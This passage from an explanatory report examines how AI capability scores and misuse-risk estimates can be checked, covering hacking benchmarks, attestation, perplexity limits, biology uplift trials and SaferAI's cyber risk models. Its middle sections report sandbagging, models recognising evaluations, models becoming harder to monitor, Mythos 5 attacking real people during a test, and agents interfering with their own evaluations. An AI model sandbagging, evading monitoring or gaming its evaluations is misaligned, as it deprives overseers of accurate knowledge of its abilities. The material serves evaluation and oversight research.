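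These four percentages match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21. Totals of 42 or 63 would also fit, but the match suggests a small test. With 21 tasks, the fall from 90.5% to 81.0% would be a difference of two tasks, and the standard error of that difference would be about 11 points, which is larger than the fall itself. Even with 84 tasks, the fall would be less than two standard errors. Results for each task might show a clearer pattern. Without them, Moonshot's figures are weak evidence that removing the data reduced the model's hacking ability at all. They are much stronger evidence that K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than K3, because a difference of 17 against 7 out of 21 is unlikely to be due to chance.

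A rival laboratory that downloads K3.1 Pro can be certain which version it is testing. It can choose its own harness, allow as many attempts as it likes and train away the model's refusals. It can also retrain the model on hacking material to see how easily the missing skill comes back. That matters more for safety than the 9.5 points, since any attacker can try the same thing. The rival needs powerful hardware, however. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at half a byte each, and running the model requires more.

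The rival can't reproduce either of Moonshot's two figures from the open weights alone. It would need the in-house tasks to reproduce the 81.0%, and both those tasks and the version trained on the full data to reproduce the 90.5%. Moonshot could hardly release that version without defeating the purpose of the exercise. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders can't check that comparison either, because it relies on the in-house test.

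No outsider appears to have published a rerun of Moonshot's test by early December 2026. The closest comparison is BB Arena's leaderboard, updated on 25 November, on which K3.1 Pro solved 12 of 100 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, and the leader, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. DeepSeek's model also beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so the order is the same on both tests, though both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. K3.1 Pro's 12% on BB Arena doesn't contradict its 81% on Moonshot's test, because the tests measure different skills. BB Arena gives models no source code or hints, and its targets are websites and the interfaces that programs use to exchange data.

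As with Moonshot, outsiders cannot fully reproduce BB Arena's scores, because it keeps some of its tasks private. It does this so that models can't have trained on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy in that respect. BB Arena also sells similar tasks as training material for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the field it measures.

### Proving a score without revealing the model or the questions

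In principle, a developer and an evaluator can combine cryptographic fingerprints with secure hardware to produce a score that a third party can trust, even if the developer won't share its weights and the evaluator won't share its questions.

The developer first computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that would change if any weight changed but can't be used to work out the weights. The evaluator does the same for the tasks and the grading program. Both publish their fingerprints before the test, so neither can later substitute a different file unnoticed.

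They then load the encrypted files into a secure processor, a chip designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its memory. The chip fingerprints everything it loads, runs the model on the tasks and releases only the score. It also signs a statement that this program, with these weights and tasks, produced a score of 46. The manufacturer built the secret signing key into the chip. A regulator or rival checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with the published ones. This procedure is called attestation.

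Both sides have to inspect the test program beforehand, because a malicious program could leak the questions through the results. The attested score also applies only to the weights that were tested. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would have to run its public service on secure processors too and let customers compare fingerprints. That would address a problem Ristea and Mavroudis documented, in which the model behind a fixed name changes.

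A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and produces a proof that it knows weights that match the published fingerprint and satisfy the equations. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. However, proving a calculation generally takes far more computing than performing it. The simulated network attack allowed K3 up to ten attempts of 100 million tokens each, or a billion in all. If proving took 1,000 times as much computing as running the model (a made-up figure), proving that one test could take as much computing as running the model for a trillion tokens.

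Spot checks would take less work than proving every stage of the test. Suppose the developer records 10,000 stages, commits to them with a fingerprint, and must then prove 500 that the evaluator picks at random. The evaluator has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one fake if the developer faked 1% of the stages, but will miss a single faked stage 95% of the time, even if that stage decides the result.

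Hacking tests are hard to check with either method, because the model interacts with other computers whose replies affect the result. Those computers would have to be inside the secure system, or the evaluator would have to vouch for them separately. Neither method can check uplift studies with human novices, because a chip can't verify what happened in a laboratory. Nor does either method improve a poor test: if the developer used a weak prompt, the chip will certify a score that is too low.

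Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records in their third level of audit and hardware attestation in their fourth. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. They estimate that an audit at either level would cost several million dollars a year. That covers continuous oversight of a whole company, so one attested test should cost much less, but they don't price it separately. Even with these audits, an unknown flaw in the cryptography could go unnoticed, and someone could tamper with chips before delivery, which is why the fourth level includes destroying samples of hardware to inspect them.

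### What each checker can rerun

Computing is a small part of the cost of checking most scores. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the billion-token network test would cost $5,000. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a first-level audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more, though they stress that these figures are loose. Much of the remaining cost is skilled people's time, at both the auditor and the AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to staff above all, and that even a million documents are useless to them without it.

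Rivals can sometimes negotiate better access than customers have. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems by agreement. These agreements depend on goodwill, and a laboratory with an embarrassing score has little reason to offer such access.

| Checker | Closed model | Open-weight model | Usually out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted auditor | From the second audit level, a sample of the developer's own tests, with safeguards off | Public tests, plus the developer's private tests if the contract includes them | Tests outside the sample; runs that the developer has deliberately hidden |
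| Regulator or government institute | Public tests, with safeguards off where the law or an agreement allows it; the developer's tests if officials can obtain the tasks | Public tests in full | Private tests whose tasks the developer need not hand over |
| Rival laboratory | Public tests on the public product, with safeguards on | Public tests in full, with safeguards trained away | Private tests; unreleased versions, such as the one behind Moonshot's 90.5% |

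## Can a reproduced score still be wrong about the model?

If ten laboratories rerun the 100 hacking tasks on the invented model and all get 46, a clerical mistake or a lucky run is unlikely. But they all used the same tasks, prompts and grader, so any fault in these affects every result. If a badly written prompt makes the model fail 15 tasks it could otherwise solve, every laboratory's score will be 15 too low. The score is then reproducible but has low validity, because it does not measure the ability that the trigger is meant to detect.

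### Errors that survive a rerun

Weak elicitation leaves part of a model's ability unmeasured. Extra training alone can make a large difference. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. Some of that gain was probably new skill rather than hidden ability, but a tester who only rewrites prompts would still miss whatever further training can add. techUK, a British trade association, notes in a summary of UK AISI's first trends report that scaffolding, the software that equips a model to work through long tasks, also remains a key factor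 in advancing frontier AI.

Security precautions can weaken elicitation too. UK AISI gave models internet access in a hacking evaluation because real attackers have it. The institute tightened that access after agents acted against real people during the test, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The change was hard to avoid, but a model could now score lower on tasks where going online would help.

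Test questions in the training data, by contrast, can make a score too high. In the invented example, 20 of the 100 hacking tasks might have been on public websites, with solutions, when the developer gathered its training text. The model might solve all 20 from memory and 26 of the other 80. Its score would be 46, but its success rate on unfamiliar tasks would be 26/80, or about 33%. Every laboratory would still get 46, because they would all be testing the same weights, which contain the memorised solutions.

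Errors in an answer key can expose this kind of memorisation. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, contain errors. A model that knew every true answer would therefore score about 93%, and one that scored 98% would almost certainly have learned the mistakes in the key.

MMLU also illustrates saturation, which occurs when models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Over the next two years, scores rose by less than four points, to 88.7% for GPT-4o and then 90.2% for GPT-4.1. AI companies have since stopped reporting the result. A saturated hacking test would still trigger an obligation set at 50%, but it would be useless for a stricter obligation aimed at much stronger models, because moderately and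 extremely capable models would both score in the nineties. Tests of scientific knowledge may already have this problem, since models are well beyond PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology, according to techUK's summary.

A rerun would not reveal sandbagging either. If the invented model could solve 70 tasks but deliberately failed 24 of them, all ten laboratories would again record 46. Testers can look for signs such as failures on easy tasks alongside successes on hard ones, or a sudden jump in score after a little extra training. They can also read the model's written reasoning, but that is becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying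 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

Anthropic measured something close to sandbagging in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal computations reviewed each transcript. A judge then rated, from 1 to 10, how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that belief shape what it did. A rating of 6 or more required a link between the belief and a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 received such a rating in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects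 a test might behave better, try harder or hold back, and only holding back is sandbagging. The audits also examined conduct rather than skill, so the 43% isn't a sandbagging rate.

### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it deceives a user when a lie would help it finish a task. The finding casts doubt on such tests, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being watched. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, records disagreement about how much developers can rely on such tests when deciding whether to release a model.

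The 96% figure matters less for capability scores. A task that asks a model to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text is obviously a test, and a model that tries its best loses no points by recognising this. Recognition would lower the score only if the model also had a reason to do badly and enough control to do it convincingly. So the finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2's hacking scores are too low, but it weakens one argument against sandbagging, that the model wouldn't notice the test. The model may also have considered that it was being tested without believing it. If it raised the same suspicion in 96% of its ordinary work, the suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use.

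Models can also be wrong about being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the UK AISI incident in simulated reruns. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The model's belief hardly matters for a capability score, because a successful attack shows that the model was able to carry it out.

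### Why a high score is stronger evidence than a low one

Weak elicitation, refusals and sandbagging can only lower a score, and saturation hides ability above the test's ceiling. Memorised questions and lenient graders can raise it. In July 2026, AI agents interfered with their own evaluations, which could also inflate a score.

Testers can usually check whether a success was genuine by reading the record of what the model did, confirming that the break-in really happened, and giving the model a fresh task of the same kind. A failure is harder to interpret, because testers can never try every combination of prompts, tools and training methods, and one they haven't tried might work.

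Some made-up numbers show the size of the difference. Half of a group of models have a dangerous hacking ability. Because of weak elicitation and sandbagging, only 60% of the dangerous models score above 50. Because of memorised questions, 5% of the harmless ones do too. Among models that score above 50, the dangerous share is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%.

Among models that score 50 or less, it is

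0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) = 30%.

A high score makes it nearly certain that a model is dangerous, while a low score leaves almost a one-in-three chance that it is. But a high score is no more conclusive than a low one if testers can't stop models from memorising answers. If 40% of the harmless models also scored above 50, a high score would mean only a 60% chance of danger and a low score a 40% chance.

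A score above a capability threshold is therefore a good reason to impose safeguards, but a score below it doesn't justify an exemption well unless the developer can also show that the testers tried hard. Even a high score shows only that the model can do the tested tasks, and real targets may be better defended.

### When a score becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

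Ordinary benchmarks reward high scores, which tempts developers to train on material close to the questions. A safety trigger gives them a reason to score low instead. The invented developer, at 46 with a threshold of 50, wants its next model to stay under 50. It could remove hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did, which may make the model less useful to attackers. It could also train the model to refuse anything that resembles the test, or give the testers clumsy tools. The last two methods lower the score, but the model is no safer if someone can bypass the refusals or supply better tools. A rerun under the same conditions would not distinguish these methods from a real improvement in safety.

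### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly over this problem in late 2026. The measure in dispute was perplexity. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage of text and records the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

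Perplexity is unusually easy to reproduce. The text is fixed and the model doesn't have to write anything, so different laboratories with the same weights would get almost the same number. But outsiders would need the pretrained model, or at least its probabilities for each token, and companies with closed models don't normally release either.

OpenAI's chief scientist first made the case on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own measurements and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

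On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded the idea into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how capable AI may become relative to people, and loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

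Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan then raised three objections to a limit based on loss.

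The first is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan used OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper one. OpenAI's longer record looks similar. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. However, a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens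 may have distorted the comparison.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. If a model's average loss is 0.90 and its developer makes the loss 50 on one token in every thousand, the average rises to about 0.95 while nearly all of the model's predictions stay the same.

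Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, but they doubt that everyone would agree on what counts as a trick. A company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to split text into tokens differently, and either change could affect the model's perplexity.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that companies could also spend the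 waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused advances would pile up and cause a sudden jump if someone stole them or the limit were relaxed.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity. Their scores on the capabilities index still rose 52% as fast as those of the leading open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would hold under such a limit, because companies would then put all their effort into the later stages of training.

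According to Larsen and colleagues, OpenAI's Pachocki had himself listed some of these difficulties, including advances outside pretraining, comparisons between laboratories and the weak connection between perplexity and practical tests. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect people to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. They also think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

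Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three other measures: the model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a safety rule is meant to control, but they are harder to check. Capability after training depends on elicitation, and Anthropic keeps its version of the index internal. Estimating the speed-up requires guessing how fast research would progress without AI, the same guess that Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires. Kaplan therefore also wants external auditors in the laboratories to verify the figures for models that the public can't access.

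### Remedies that make public checking harder

Keeping test questions secret, as BB Arena does with some of its tasks, prevents memorisation and stops a developer from training a model to fail those particular questions. But outsiders then can't look for faulty questions, as anyone could with MMLU. Evaluators can partly fix this by publishing old tasks once they have replaced them, so that outsiders can at least check last year's score. The replacements may be harder or easier, though, so a score of 46 may not mean the same thing in both years.

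An independent team can do its own elicitation, with the safeguards off and permission to train the model further. For perplexity, Larsen and colleagues suggest a training pass that tries to recover abilities the company has deliberately hidden, and this could also expose some sandbagging on other tests. The resulting score is likely to be more valid but harder to reproduce, because few outsiders can get that access and the team may have to withhold its best methods, which would also help attackers. Two skilled teams may well report different scores. Most elicitation errors lower a score, so the higher one will often be closer to the model's real ability, provided the gap is larger than chance would explain and neither team has counted memorised answers.

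A developer can sign a statement about facts that only it knows. It might declare that it did not train the model on the test or teach it to underperform, and that it gave the testers tools as good as those its own engineers use. This kind of attestation rests on the company's word, unlike the signature of a secure chip. The public can check that the statement exists but not that it is true, at least until an auditor finds contrary evidence in the training logs or an employee comes forward. A legal penalty for false statements would give the developer a reason to be careful, but it would do little about a model that sandbags without the developer's knowledge, because the developer could then sign in good faith.

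## How is a catastrophe risk estimate built, and which parts can be checked?

The hypothetical developer multiplied three made-up factors to get its estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year. A fuller estimate of misuse risk uses four: how many attacks people attempt each year, what share of them use the model, how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success, and how much harm a successful attack does.

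Suppose a developer wants to estimate how many deaths its model will add through biological attacks. All the numbers here are invented. The developer expects 10 attempts a year worldwide and thinks half of them will use the model. It thinks the model raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The estimate is then

10 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 200

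expected deaths a year. In practice this would mean about one extra successful attack every five years, and no extra deaths in most years.

### How errors spread through the chain

The developer doesn't know any of these factors exactly. Suppose it is 90% confident that each true value lies within a factor of three of its guess, so that the number of attempts is somewhere between about 3 and 30. Analysts often describe such an error with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, and independent errors partly cancel when they add up. Four independent errors of equal size combine into one that is √4 = 2 times as large on the logarithmic scale, so the product is uncertain by a factor of

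3<sup>2</sup> = 9.

The 90% range therefore runs from about 22 deaths a year to 1,800. If the errors all move together, nothing cancels. The factor is then 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, and the range runs from about 2.5 deaths to 16,200. This could happen if attackers are more competent than the developer thinks, because competent attackers may attempt more attacks, adopt the model sooner and do more damage each time. (Both ranges go slightly too high, since the share of attempts that use the model can't be three times 0.5.)

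The developer also has to decide whether to report the median or the average of the distribution. If the median is 200 deaths a year, the average is higher because of the long upper tail. It is about 490 if the errors in the inputs are independent. A risk threshold of 300 deaths a year would then trigger obligations for a developer that reported the average but not for one that reported the median, even if both used the same inputs.

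Measuring one factor perfectly would still leave a wide range. If the developer knew the rise in success rate exactly, the other three factors would still make the estimate uncertain by a factor of 3<sup>√3</sup>, or about 6.7. The range would shrink only to between 30 and 1,340 deaths a year.

### Attempts, use of the model and harm

There is little public data on attempted cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They found that attackers reveal little, and mostly about attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report attacks they have noticed. Intelligence agencies and the police presumably know more, but auditors and rival laboratories can't see their files, and regulators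 may not be able to either.

For biological weapons, the best public evidence is how rare attacks have been. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. If some kind of attack succeeded once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be about 5%, so 30 years without one would make a higher rate unlikely. Anyone can check this calculation. But the bound applies only to the number of attempts multiplied by their success rate, and only to the period before strong AI was available.

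The developer has the best evidence on how many attackers use its model, because it can search its own logs. An auditor with access to the logs could repeat the search, but neither can tell from a prompt about growing bacteria whether the user is a student or a terrorist. If the weights are public, nobody has complete logs. SaferAI's nine risk models avoid the problem by assuming that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that determined attackers can still get round most safeguards. Because of the assumption, better safeguards would not lower the estimate unless someone added a factor for them.

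Harm per success is easiest to estimate for common crimes, but even those estimates differ. Ransomware is one example, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In one source that Murray and colleagues consulted, about 30% of victims paid. In a survey by the security company Sophos, 56% paid and got their data back, but Sophos may have asked only about each victim's worst attack.

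The average harm from catastrophes depends on events that may not have happened yet. If a type of attack kills 10 people 99% of the time and 100,000 people 1% of the time, the average is about 1,010 deaths. An analyst with records of 50 such attacks would have a 60% chance of seeing only the small ones. In that case, the analyst would estimate the average at 10 deaths, about a hundred times too low, and a second analyst using the same records would make the same error.

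### What uplift trials have measured

The rise in success rate is the only factor researchers can measure by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

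Few people in either group finished the three core tasks: 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

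The four-factor chain uses a difference in percentage points, so the analyst has to convert the ratio from the pooled analysis. For the three core tasks together, that ratio was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, it gives a rise of 2.1 points, with a range from a fall of 2.0 to a rise of 8.9. In the invented chain, the central figure would give about 105 deaths a year and the upper one about 445. The lower one would give a negative number, meaning that the AI hindered the attackers.

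To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point rise in the invented example, from 5% to 9%, a trial would need about 640 people in each group, or eight times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Hong and colleagues scheduled about 24,000 hours of participants' time, which would cost $600,000 at an assumed $25 an hour. Participants in the larger trial would cost about $5 million, before paying for the laboratory, staff and materials. A government or a well-funded auditor could afford this, though perhaps not for every new model. To test a closed model, they would also need the developer to provide a version without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, like the versions Hong and colleagues used. The results also go out of date. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial ended, and developers have released much stronger models since.

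Results differ greatly when the work is done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

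Applying Zhang's ratio to the same 6.6% baseline would give a rise of 21 points and about 1,040 deaths a year, ten times the figure from the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial is the better guide for an attack that involves physical work, because it included the manual skills that computer tasks leave out. In the molecular cloning task, the AI models also often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials. But Zhang found that the AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a trial with novices may understate the help that a more skilled user would get.

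Earlier public studies don't help much in choosing between the two figures. According to Hong and colleagues, most of them tested planning or finding information on paper, and the few done in real laboratories were short or had ten or fewer participants. Researchers can't randomly assign AI to a government's spies and count the successful break-ins, and they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. In these cases analysts have to ask experts.

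### Asking experts what a score means

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single step in a cyberattack. The question was how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware once it had got into a large company's systems. The researchers told the experts to assume a 25% chance without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied in another study. The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark that records how long the fastest human team took on each task. The times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from an AI that could reliably solve that task but none harder.

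The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They dropped the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the task. The remaining estimates of the chance of success were 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

The wide second range came mostly from a split between two discussion groups. On the hardest task, the three remaining experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both gave 38%. That is at least 45 points above the 25% baseline in the first group and 13 points above it in the second. Everyone had the same information about what the AI could do. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that solved such hard problems would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware work is messier than isolated puzzles and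 that few criminals know how to use AI well. Rerunning Cybench to get a more exact score would not settle this disagreement.

With five people, and discussion only within groups, some of the gap could be due to who persuaded whom. Murray and colleagues published the task descriptions and every estimate, so another team could repeat the exercise with new experts, but it might well get a different answer.

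### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The nine cyber models extend this method to whole attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each one multiplies the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. An attacker has to get through every step, such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights and copying the data, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each step. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

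The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this second stage, and nine took part. Each gave estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. The panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. SaferAI's own account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, says the panel cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, so replicating it would be far cheaper than replicating a laboratory trial. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

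Human experts and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were close, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total damage by much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times more. The human experts also differed among themselves. One gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of the figure for a world without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

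The estimate for small-firm ransomware without AI is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

None of the first three numbers comes from a direct count. To arrive at 10 groups, Murray and colleagues assumed that the leading ransomware services have about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with a service's software, and that about 200 of these affiliates are skilled ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack small firms of the right size, that 40% of the groups still left both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

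Three separate calculations estimated how many attacks a ten-person group attempts in a year. The first, based on how long an attack takes, gave 150. The second, based on past successes, gave 350, and the third, based on how many ransoms a group might need to keep its members motivated, gave 400. The final estimate was 200, with most weight given to the first calculation.

### Which assumption drives the answer?

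The table below shows the ranges of the simulated experts' estimates for small-firm ransomware with the AI of late 2025. The last column is the top of each range divided by the bottom.

| Factor | Without AI | With late-2025 AI (5th to 95th percentile) | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 3.7 to 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 71 to 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.44% to 15% | 34 |
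| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $279,000 to $1.8 million | 7 |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $192,000 to $1.1 million | 6 |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | 199 |

The total is uncertain by a factor of about 14 in either direction from its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, more than the ninefold error in the invented chain. If AI could solve every task in the two benchmarks, the range would be $30 million to $2.9 billion.

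The chance of success has the widest range because the baseline contains nine steps that can fail, and small disagreements about each step can add up to a large disagreement about the total. If each step worked 74% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 6.6% of the time. Raising each step to 80% would double that to about 13%.

No factor dominates in all nine scenarios. In some, AI mainly brings in more attackers, and in others it mainly helps attackers succeed or do more damage. The experts on the ransomware panel disagreed about whether lack of skill is what keeps new criminals out. Some argued that getting accepted by a ransomware service is harder than acquiring the skills. No capability evaluation measures that barrier, which at one service, LockBit, used to include a deposit of one bitcoin.

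A risk estimate also depends on the rule for turning test results into an input for the model. In Murray and colleagues' data, the best result on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, came from an OpenAI system that solved five tasks. In their ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although only two of the five it solved were among them. Another analyst could accept every test result but choose a different rule, such as using the hardest task solved, which would put the system at number 41.

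The models also assume that defences stay fixed as AI improves and that the factors are independent, and both assumptions affect the total. However, each simulation run uses one expert's answers throughout, so that expert's general optimism or pessimism affects every factor in the run. A commenter on SaferAI's account objected that very profitable attacks would attract many more attackers, while heavy losses would push victims to improve their defences. SaferAI agreed this was a weakness but said modelling such links would mean asking experts for even more numbers.

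### A transparent model is not a verified one

A model is transparent if its inputs, formula and reasoning are public, so that anyone can rerun the arithmetic. It is verified if someone has checked its inputs against real-world evidence and found them correct. The ransomware baseline is transparent but not verified. SaferAI acknowledges that it has not yet tested its models against real incident data, and advises against using the numbers directly for decisions.

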